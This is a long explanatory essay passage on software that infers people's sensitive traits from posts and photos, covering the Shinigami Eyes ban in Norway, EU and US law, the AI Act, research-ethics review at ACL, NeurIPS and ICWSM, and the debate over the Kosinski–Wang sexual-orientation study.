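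On 14 June 2022, the Norwegian Data Protection Authority, Datatilsynet, announced its decision to ban Shinigami Eyes in Norway. According to MLex's *Browser extension Shinigami Eyes banned by Norwegian data watchdog* (2022), the grounds were that the operator had no legal basis for processing people's data and hadn't given enough information about how it did so. The ban thus concerned the processing of personal data rather than the publication of the code.

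Another complainant, the Norwegian branch of Women's Declaration International, was only partly satisfied. The group, which opposes treating transgender women as women, told the campaigning site 4W that the regulator had wrongly accepted the tool's purpose as legitimate (*Internet App Targeting Women Banned in Norway*). If that account of the decision is right, a legitimate purpose wasn't enough to make the labels lawful.

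Norwegian law allows some public judgements about named people. In December 2021, the country's Supreme Court allowed a website to publish anonymous users' ratings of doctors. Songe-Møller and Aaserud, in *The Norwegian Supreme Court's decision on what constitutes a "Legitimate Interest"*, explain that free speech and the public's interest in information can outweigh the privacy of professionals. Patients need to know about a doctor's work when choosing one. Shinigami Eyes, by contrast, labels people by their opinions, including private people.

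The extension remained available after the ban. In April 2025, Chrome Web Store's *Shinigami Eyes* page still offered it and listed 60,000 users. It had been updated in October 2024, more than two years after the ban. In May 2026, Firefox Browser Add-ons' *Shinigami Eyes* page listed nearly 37,000 users, according to a copy on another website. The GDPR applies to foreign operators who monitor people's behaviour in Europe, but a regulator can't easily collect a fine from someone whose name and country it doesn't know. Even if it could shut the service down, others could run the public code with their own list.

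### What the digital omnibus would change

The European Commission proposed the digital omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other laws, in November 2025. The package hasn't yet changed the rules described here. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The European Parliament is expected to agree its own position in February 2027, after which the institutions have to negotiate (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026).

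An early draft of the Commission's proposal, leaked in 2025, would have limited Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive attribute, removing most inferences from its protection. The Commission dropped that idea before publishing the proposal, but it still wanted to narrow the definition of personal data so that coded records would more often fall outside the GDPR. A company that received political labels with random codes instead of usernames could then have argued that the law didn't apply to it. White confirms in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the member states would keep the current definition and add rules on coding.

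Rudl also reports that the member states want to let companies train AI on personal data if they have a legitimate interest, while giving people a right to object. This might make it easier to train a user classifier on public posts. Anyone who then ran the classifier on identifiable people would still need a legal basis.

### Why the AI Act misses most text classifiers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, includes a ban that applies to these tools only if they use biometric data. Since February 2025, nobody may sell or use an AI system that sorts individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. Biometric data come from technical processing of physical or behavioural characteristics, such as a face or a way of walking. The Commission's guidelines give the example of a system that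 infers social-media users' politics from the faces in their photographs to send them political messages.

A program that infers the same opinions from the words of people's posts falls outside the ban. The software that Kosinski and Wang used to infer sexual orientation from faces would be illegal as a product, but a more accurate program that analyses posts might not be. M3 analyses profile pictures, but it infers age and gender, which the ban doesn't mention. Someone could argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic, but the argument would be weak for a classifier that mainly counts subjects and slogans.

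The Act also lists "high-risk" uses, including the screening of job applicants and some uses by police, immigration authorities and insurers. Providers of such systems must test and document them and make human oversight possible. A text classifier that ranks applicants by personality would count as high-risk. These rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest.

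The Act exempts free and open-source AI systems unless somebody markets or uses them for a banned or high-risk purpose, or they fall under certain transparency rules. It also exempts systems made solely for scientific research, and it does not apply to national security at all. A university that publishes a text classifier for religion would therefore have few duties under the Act, while a company that built it into hiring software would have many. A use-restricted licence might even leave the university worse off, because the exemption is meant for software that people can freely use and change.

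### US law: many rules with gaps between them

The United States has no general federal privacy statute. Separate laws cover areas such as medical records and credit reports, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In December 2024, it accused the data broker Gravy Analytics of unlawfully selling information about people's sensitive characteristics, such as religious views and political activities, derived from their phone locations. The FTC's argument could also apply to inferences from posts, but the agency has to bring each case itself, and its priorities change with its leadership.

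Some US states regulate inferences directly. California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information if a business uses them to profile someone's characteristics or attitudes. The state's attorney general concluded in 2022 that residents can ask to see these inferences, even when a business derived them from public sources. Colorado generally requires consent for inferences about ethnic origin, religion, health, sexuality or citizenship. Washington State protects health information that an algorithm infers from other data, and lets people sue over violations.

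These laws would do little against many of the misusers discussed earlier. California's law applies only to larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, so it doesn't cover harassers, universities or police forces. Colorado's list of sensitive inferences doesn't include political opinions. State laws also often exempt information that people have made public, so a company that works from public posts could argue that it doesn't need consent.

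The First Amendment's protection of free speech also limits what US legislators can do. In 2011, the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use of records of the drugs doctors prescribed, partly because creating and sharing information can be speech. Lower courts have treated source code as speech too. A law against publishing user classifiers would therefore face a serious constitutional challenge. A law against using them to reject job applicants would be easier to defend because it regulates what an employer does.

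### Limits on government monitoring

The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by government agencies, but courts generally find that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in what they post publicly. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term phone location records because together they reveal so much about a person's life. A profile that software assembles from ten years of posts arguably does too. But Carpenter's phone company collected his locations automatically, whereas people choose to post, and the Supreme Court hasn't extended the ruling to public posts.

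The First Amendment forbids the government from punishing people for lawful opinions, but being watched may not be enough for a lawsuit. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), people challenged the US Army's surveillance of civilian political activity, saying it discouraged them from speaking. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because they hadn't shown a specific harm. ICE agents visited Paigelynn Gonyea and asked her to delete a post. Under *Laird*, she would have a better chance in court than someone who had stopped posting out of fear.

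The Privacy Act of 1974 is more relevant because it forbids federal agencies to keep records "describing how any individual exercises rights guaranteed by the First Amendment", which would seem to include a file on somebody's political posts. But it allows such records if a statute or the person authorises them, or if they are relevant to an authorised law-enforcement activity. An agency that monitors posts to protect its staff would surely rely on the law-enforcement exception. The Act also protects only citizens and permanent residents, so it excludes visa applicants, for whom a wrong label may matter most.

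Congress has considered narrower limits. In April 2024, the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a court order to get, but the Senate didn't pass it. The My Body, My Data Act, reintroduced in 2025, would restrict companies' use of reproductive-health data. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse.

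*Stop the Chill* (2026), by Allie Maloney of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, asks Congress to go further and bar any law-enforcement agency that receives federal money from using AI for sentiment analysis of whole populations' online speech. Maloney argues that such systems flag people for their views instead of their actions, and that both the political left and right have reason to worry. In 2021, for example, the US Postal Service tracked right-wing accounts that discussed protests against lockdowns.

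The proposal would reach many local police forces through their funding, and it wouldn't require a victim to prove harm. Which practices it banned would depend on its wording. ICE's count of negative references looks like sentiment analysis, but the agency could say that it examines only posts about itself, not a whole population's speech. Programs that infer religion or readiness to protest don't measure sentiment, so police could keep using them unless Congress defined the banned practice more broadly.

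### A right to reasonable inferences

In *A Right to Reasonable Inferences*, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2019) argue that even the GDPR protects people too little against conclusions others draw about them. Someone who can correct a wrong birth date can hardly prove that a prediction about their future behaviour is false. European courts had also been reluctant to let people challenge assessments under data-protection law. In 2014, for example, the Court of Justice ruled that an official's legal analysis of a residence application wasn't the applicant's personal data, although the facts in it were.

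Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a new right covering "high-risk" inferences, which invade privacy or damage someone's reputation, and are hard to verify but still used for important decisions. Before relying on one, the controller would have to explain why the source data are an acceptable basis for it, why the inference is relevant to the decision, and whether the data and method are statistically reliable. The person could then challenge an unreasonable inference.

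Suppose an employer wants to use Pera and Aiello's classifier to reject applicants who take part in protests. The employer would have to explain why it is acceptable to search Reddit comments for this and how protesting is relevant to the job. It would also have to report that more than half the flagged comments in the researchers' test were false alarms. Better software would reduce the false alarms but would not provide the other two explanations. Requiring those explanations is an advantage over rules that deal only with accuracy, which a reliable classifier for religion could satisfy.

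Regulators or courts would have to decide what makes an inference acceptable, and they may disagree. An insurer might want to use a clue to reckless driving that its customers think it has no right to consider. Companies would also object to revealing methods that competitors could copy or applicants could game. To show that a classifier infers religion reliably, a company would have to test it on people whose religion it knows, which could lead it to collect more sensitive data.

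The gap that Wachter and Mittelstadt identified has since narrowed. The rulings of 2022 and 2023 brought indirect and even incorrect inferences under Article 9. In December 2023, the Court also ruled that producing a credit score can be an automated decision under the GDPR if a lender relies heavily on the score. This gives the person scored rights against the company that calculated it. The same reasoning could apply to a firm that sells personality scores to employers.

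The proposed right would still do little against a harasser, who makes no formal decision and gives no reasons. It would also help only people who find out that someone has made an inference about them. An employer who rejects an applicant because of a label has good reason not to mention it.

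## What does research ethics ask of the authors, and how well does review work?

Most of the laws that cover user classifiers apply to the people who run them and place few limits on those who publish them. But researchers also answer to their own profession. A university ethics board may examine their plans before a study begins, and reviewers examine the paper before a conference or journal publishes it.

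### What an ethics board examines

US universities call their ethics boards institutional review boards, or IRBs. They exist mainly because of abuses in medical research, and they ask the questions one would ask about a drug trial: whether participants have agreed to take part, what might happen to them, and who will see their records.

The federal rules apply only to research on "human subjects". The 1981 and 1991 regulations, quoted in a National Academies Press history of the rules, define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains either data through interaction or "identifiable private information". Downloading someone's tweets involves no interaction, and a board may decide that a public tweet isn't private, in which case the study needs no review.

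If the board decides otherwise, the study may still be exempt. The current rule, which the Social Security Administration reproduces, exempts research that reuses existing information about identifiable people if that information is publicly available. Recording the data without identities is a separate way to qualify, so a team that relies on public data needn't remove names. In principle, a researcher could label 100,000 named accounts by sexual orientation without a full review.

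Inferring sensitive attributes from public posts may count as human-subjects research, because the current definition of a human subject includes people about whom a researcher "generates" identifiable private information. A label saying that a particular man is gay seems to fit that definition, even if every post behind it was public. But the research may still be exempt, because the exemption depends on whether the source material is public.

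Even a full review would leave out most of the people a classifier can harm. Under the federal rules, boards should not count the long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. If a team trains a classifier on posts by 1,000 supporters of a protest movement, the board may ask how the team will store those posts, but it isn't supposed to consider what happens when a police force runs the classifier on 100,000 other people.

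Kaffee and colleagues got approval from the University of Copenhagen's ethics board to survey language-technology researchers about misuse, even though the survey was anonymous. Yet under the US rules, a team that infers strangers' religion from public posts might never need review by a full board. Kaffee and colleagues note that all EU-funded projects undergo an ethics review. In machine learning, however, boards usually examine studies with human participants or annotators and rarely consider the wider effects on society.

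Michael Bernstein and colleagues tried to fill this gap at Stanford University by setting up an Ethics and Society Review for an AI grant programme. Applicants had to describe the risks their project posed to society and commit to ways of reducing them, and they received no money until they had completed the process. In a survey after the first year, 58 percent of the researchers said the review had influenced the design of their project. The sample was small, with a margin of error from 37 to 77 percent, and the researchers were rating a panel that had some power over their grants. Still, the review takes place before anything is built, when plans are easiest to change.

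### What the conferences ask

Computer scientists publish much of their work at conferences, and three sets of conference rules matter most for user classifiers. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on natural language processing (NLP), the study of software that handles human language. NeurIPS is a leading machine-learning conference, and ICWSM specialises in social media. All three require authors to complete a checklist.

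Authors who submit through ACL Rolling Review, the ACL's shared reviewing system, must state whether they have discussed the risks of their work. Under the guidance, which mentions surveillance, they should consider harm from software that works correctly, from software that makes mistakes, such as mislabelling a bystander, and from deliberate misuse, such as harassment. The guidance also warns that some data sources forbid inferring users' gender, sexual orientation or health.

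ICWSM asks authors the most direct questions. Its template on Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, includes a checklist where authors state whether they discussed potential misuse and what they did to prevent it, such as responsible release or access control. According to AAAI, which organizes the conference, the checklist was mandatory for 2025 papers and didn't count towards the page limit.

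The NeurIPS (2026) code of ethics states that "Surveillance should not be used to predict gender, race, sexuality" or other protected characteristics. If collecting millions of public profiles is surveillance, M3, which predicts gender, would break this rule. But the code doesn't define surveillance, so authors can easily conclude that their work doesn't count. The code also calls for controlled release of models with a high risk of misuse, for example by making users accept a code of conduct. Yet under the same code, papers should also include enough information for others to reproduce the results, and anyone who can reproduce a classifier can avoid the controls on its release.

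### What happens after a poor answer

An unfavourable checklist answer rarely gets a paper rejected. ACL Rolling Review accepts a "no" if the authors justify it, but rejects a paper without review if they systematically leave out answers or reasons. NeurIPS also tells reviewers that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, but it rejects papers without review if they lack the checklist.

This leniency is reasonable because authors would stop admitting risks if doing so could get their papers rejected. But the same policy lets authors satisfy the checklist by writing that a government could use their classifier to find gay people, even if they release the classifier anyway.

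Reviewers can flag a paper for a separate ethics review. In *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, Alikhani and Prabhakaran (2024) complain that a "huge majority" of flagged papers arrive with no justification. They say that a paper should pose an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field to warrant a full ethics review, and that a sensitive topic or a missing ethics section isn't enough.

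That standard works poorly for user classifiers. Researchers have been predicting people's politics from their posts for well over a decade, so another program that does so is well within the norms. A practice can therefore escape scrutiny because it is common, even though it may harm more people for the same reason.

ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* include a sample review of a system that would "out" LGBTQIA people, some of them falsely. The reviewer sees no way to avoid the harm and concludes that the best the authors can do is promise not to release their model, data and code. The reviewer doesn't recommend rejecting the paper.

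NeurIPS ethics reviewers can only comment on a paper, but the program chairs may reject it on ethical grounds in extreme cases. The ACL ethics committee, in its *ethical review recommendations*, encourages ordinary reviewers and chairs at ACL conferences to make such decisions rather than leave ethics to specialists.

Since the 2025 EMNLP conference, the ACL has published the completed checklists of accepted papers. In *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), ACL Rolling Review says it hopes authors will think harder if colleagues can read their answers, and warns that incorrect or misleading answers can get a paper rejected without review. Publishing the checklists at least makes omissions visible. One long paper at a 2026 ACL conference was published with the question about risks left blank.

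### What researchers said they did

The survey by Kaffee and colleagues gives a rough picture of practice before these rules took their current form. They advertised it on Twitter, mailing lists and Reddit from April to June 2022. Of the 256 people who started it, 48 finished, and most of those 48 were academics in Europe or North America.

Of the 48 respondents, 77 percent called dual use somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 percent thought about it often or always. 31.8 percent said they took no steps to prevent misuse, and another 22.7 percent relied mainly on choosing tasks that seemed hard to abuse. These two percentages match 14 and 10 out of 44 answers, so they may not cover all 48 people. Respondents mostly considered misuse while planning a project or writing it up, and less after publication, when strangers can use the software.

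With so few respondents, chance alone could move the 46 percent by about 14 points either way. The sample is also self-selected. People who finish a survey about misuse probably care about it more than their colleagues do, though a few had other motives for answering, including one who wrote "Please don't ruin science." The share of the whole field that took no steps may well have been higher than 46 percent.

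Only 37.5 percent felt positive about the support they got from their institutions. Kaffee and colleagues therefore drew up eight questions for conferences to add to their own checklists. Authors say whether they have stated the intended use of what they release, and whether anyone could use it for surveillance or military purposes, or to oppress or manipulate people. They also say whether they used any available help to limit misuse, had relevant ethics training and got an ethics board to review the work for dual use.

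Nearly anyone who builds a user classifier would have to answer "yes" to the checklist's question about surveillance, and most would have to answer "yes" to the one about oppression. The checklist has no guidance on what to do after a "yes". It also has no question about how much the release adds to what people can already do, so a program that splits biographies at commas gets the same "yes" as a strong classifier for religion. Many authors have to answer "no" to the last question, because their board doesn't review dual use. Kaffee and colleagues call checklists a starting point, which seems right.

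### Has practice improved?

No published study seems to have compared what authors release with and without such questions. The statements themselves are not encouraging, because Pera and Aiello and the developers of *SocioXplorer* all wrote about misuse and still published their tools. Such questions may, however, have stopped other teams from releasing tools that therefore remain unknown.

The literature review *NLP Privacy Risk Identification in Social Media (NLP-PRISM)* (Goswami, Naveen Kumar and Das, 2026) covers 203 peer-reviewed papers published up to December 2024, selected from 3,982 records. The papers address six tasks, such as detecting emotions, offensive language or a writer's dialect. Depending on the task, only 2 to 9 percent explicitly discussed preserving privacy. Twelve papers gave explicit methods for anonymizing data, only 19 described any way of reducing privacy risks,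 and about 4 percent addressed the risk of profiling users.

These counts are uncertain. The review's summary table marks anonymization and profiling as "well-covered" for most of the six tasks, which is hard to reconcile with twelve papers and 4 percent. Not every paper needs the same safeguards, either, since a study of restaurant reviews may expose very little. On the other hand, Goswami and colleagues used privacy terms in their search, so their sample may contain a larger share of privacy-minded papers than the field as a whole.

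An experiment in the same review suggests one reason why safeguards are rare. Goswami and colleagues hid names, organisations and places in the training texts, garbled a small part of what remained, and trained models on the result. The F1 score stayed at 0.84 for a model that judged whether a text was positive or negative, but fell from 0.58 to 0.35 for a model that guessed the first language of people writing in English. Someone who studies opinions can therefore protect the writers with little loss of performance, but the developer of a user classifier wants the information that the safeguard removes.

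### Are public posts fair material?

Many researchers think they need no permission to study what people have published. Nobody asks permission to quote a letter to the editor, and asking millions of users would be impossible. Results based only on users who agreed would also misrepresent everyone else. And strict rules for universities would leave the study of social media to companies and governments, which publish much less of what they find.

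In 2016, two Danish researchers took this view to an extreme by releasing data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames, sexual preferences and answers to intimate questions. They argued that all of the data was or had been public, and that they were merely presenting it in a more useful form.

Michael Zimmer, a scholar of internet ethics, was among their critics. He had met the same argument in an earlier case, where the researchers had been far more careful. In 2008, a team at Harvard released the Facebook data of an entire class of students at an unnamed college. An ethics board had approved the study, the team had removed the names, and users of the data had to accept terms of use. Within days, Zimmer worked out from the accompanying documents that the college was Harvard. He also pointed out that the team had used student assistants to collect the profiles,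 and that these assistants could see profiles that some students had shown only to others at Harvard.

Critics like Zimmer often draw on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. She argues that people share information in settings with their own expectations about who will receive it, what it concerns and on what terms it may be passed on, so dividing information into public and private is too simple. A new use breaks those expectations if it changes any of these without good reason, even if the information was never secret.

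Suppose a woman writes in an open forum for new parents that she hasn't slept properly for weeks. She expects other parents to read this and offer advice. A program then combines the remark with 200 others and labels her as probably depressed, and an employer reads the label. The recipient has changed from parents to an employer, and the information has changed from a complaint about sleep to an estimate of her health. She didn't agree to either change by posting in an open forum.

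This explains what seems wrong about the OkCupid release better than asking whether the profiles were public. The theory is harder to apply when expectations conflict. A politician might expect only supporters to read a post, but voters have a good claim to study it. Expectations also change with practice. If everyone comes to assume that employers profile applicants, profiling no longer violates expectations, though it may be just as harmful. Nissenbaum responds by asking whether the new use serves the purposes of the setting and people's wider interests, but researchers and critics then have to argue about those purposes and interests instead.

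### What people accept

Researchers can at least ask users what they expect. In 2018, Casey Fiesler and Nicholas Proferes reported that few of the Twitter users they surveyed had known that researchers could study their public tweets. Most thought researchers shouldn't do so without consent, but their answers depended heavily on who was doing the study and its topic.

For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a program that lists what a language model might infer from a person's ChatGPT history. Eighteen regular users judged 215 such inferences about themselves. They felt curious more often than distressed, and rated their comfort at 4.0 out of 5 on average.

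Despite the average rating, 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for 23 inferences that people found both intrusive and surprising. In 15 cases, people considered an inference correct but didn't want it brought up. One participant called a correct conclusion about legal records and gender identity "a little bit of a violation", given the political climate.

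Monteiro and colleagues found that participants' comfort with different uses of the same inferences depended heavily on the recipient. Average comfort was 3.75 for the AI company that ran the chatbot, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside services that would act on the user's behalf. Participants explained that they had chosen to deal with the company and got something in return. This fits Nissenbaum's theory well, because only the information's recipient and use changed.

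It is less clear what the result means for public posts. People who use a chatbot expect the company's software to process what they write, whereas people who post on Reddit are mostly addressing other people. The participants were few and unusually familiar with AI, and nobody asked them about researchers, employers or the police. But if they were wary of advertisers, they would probably not welcome a stranger running a downloaded classifier on their posts.

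### Warning people or handing over a tool

When researchers discover that software can infer something dangerous about people, publishing the discovery lets those people protect themselves, but it also shows everyone else that the method works. The best-known dispute over this began in 2017, when Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang released a study on predicting sexual orientation from photographs.

They collected 35,326 pictures from a US dating site, where users had stated which gender they were looking for. An existing face-recognition network turned each face into a list of numbers, and a simple statistical model learned which numbers went with which orientation. Given one photo each of a gay and a straight man, the model picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time, and the figure for women was 71 percent. With five photos per person, the figures rose to 91 and 83 percent.

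As with the Facebook Likes, these percentages measure how often the model picks the gay man from a pair of one gay and one straight man. Finding gay men in a crowd is harder. In a test with 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, only 47 of the 100 men with the highest scores were gay, though such a list would still be dangerous in a country that imprisons gay men.

Gay-rights groups called the research flawed and dangerous. Kosinski and Wang had linked their results to a theory that hormones before birth shape both faces and sexual orientation. The psychologist Alexander Todorov and two computer scientists disputed this explanation, arguing that the program could have picked up glasses, make-up, beards and camera angles, which are matters of habit and fashion.

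John Leuner's replication, which used 20,910 new photographs from dating sites, gives this criticism some support. A model given only heavily blurred faces was right for 63 percent of men and 72 percent of women, so colour and brightness alone carried predictive information. But Leuner found that deliberate changes to make-up, glasses, facial hair or head position didn't affect the predictions. His study did not establish how much of the predictive information came from the shape of the face.

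The critics' point matters for science but does little to reduce the danger. If police can identify gay men by how they take selfies, those men are at risk even though the theory about hormones is wrong. The risk would be smaller if the program failed on other kinds of pictures. It might, because men on a dating site want to attract partners and may present themselves accordingly, while a man hiding his sexuality probably would not.

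Kosinski and Wang defended publishing their study as a warning. According to Hagendorff, they argued that silence would deprive people of the chance to take precautions and lawmakers of the chance to act. They also hoped that a world with less privacy would be full of tolerant, well-educated people, which Hagendorff finds naive given current politics. The argument about precautions is weaker for faces than for posts, since people can delete a revealing comment but can't easily keep their face out of other people's photos. The argument about lawmakers has held up better. The EU has since banned AI systems that infer sexual orientation from biometric data, though this doesn't show that the study led to the ban.

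### Forbidden knowledge

Hagendorff wants researchers to treat some results as "forbidden knowledge", too dangerous to share freely. Before publishing, they would consider how many people might be harmed, how badly and how soon, how much skill misuse would take, and whether anyone would notice. A finished classifier for religion would do badly on most of these counts because it takes little skill to run, the people it labels may never find out, and the harm could be severe in some countries.

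A journal with such concerns could delay a paper, ask for a staged release or limit who receives the details. Hagendorff concedes several difficulties. Companies don't need to publish in journals, and academics can put a paper online before any reviewer has seen it. When other researchers asked mathematicians what they would do with an algorithm that broke common encryption, a typical answer was to post it at once. Scientists build careers on publications, so they have reason to play down the risks. Secrecy also makes results harder to check, and can be used as a marketing trick.

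Gary Marchant and Lynda Pope, as summarised by Kaffee and colleagues, oppose research bans. They argue that nobody can enforce a ban across borders, that harmful uses are hard to foresee, and that interested parties could exploit a ban. They would rather prohibit the misuse itself. That works against an employer who can be sued, but it offers little to people whose own government misuses the tools.

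Hagendorff also overstates what not publishing could have achieved. He assumes that many harms, such as "election rigging", wouldn't have occurred if psychologists hadn't published their work on predicting personality. Yet the investigations of Cambridge Analytica didn't show that its personality scores changed any votes. He is more persuasive when he replies to researchers who say that someone else will do the work anyway. He cites evidence that people imitate both good and bad conduct, so a team that holds back may lead others to do the same.

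Hagendorff's position is more moderate than the term "forbidden knowledge" suggests. He wants to limit how researchers share their results but rejects restrictions on basic research. He even thinks that scientists who work for intelligence agencies may have a duty to reveal dangerous methods, so that elected representatives can decide whether to allow them. Computer-security researchers already do something similar when they report a flaw privately and publish it once the maker has fixed it. Hagendorff points out that attribute inference may have no such fix. A software update can't stop people's posts from revealing their religion, for example.

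Researchers can publish a warning without publishing a working tool. Lermen and colleagues published their agent's results but not the agent, and users can act on those results without the code. People who build defences need more detail because they often have to simulate an attack, and critics need enough to test whether a result is real. Leuner ran such a test without the original photographs, but he had to collect thousands more from dating sites, presumably without asking the people in them.
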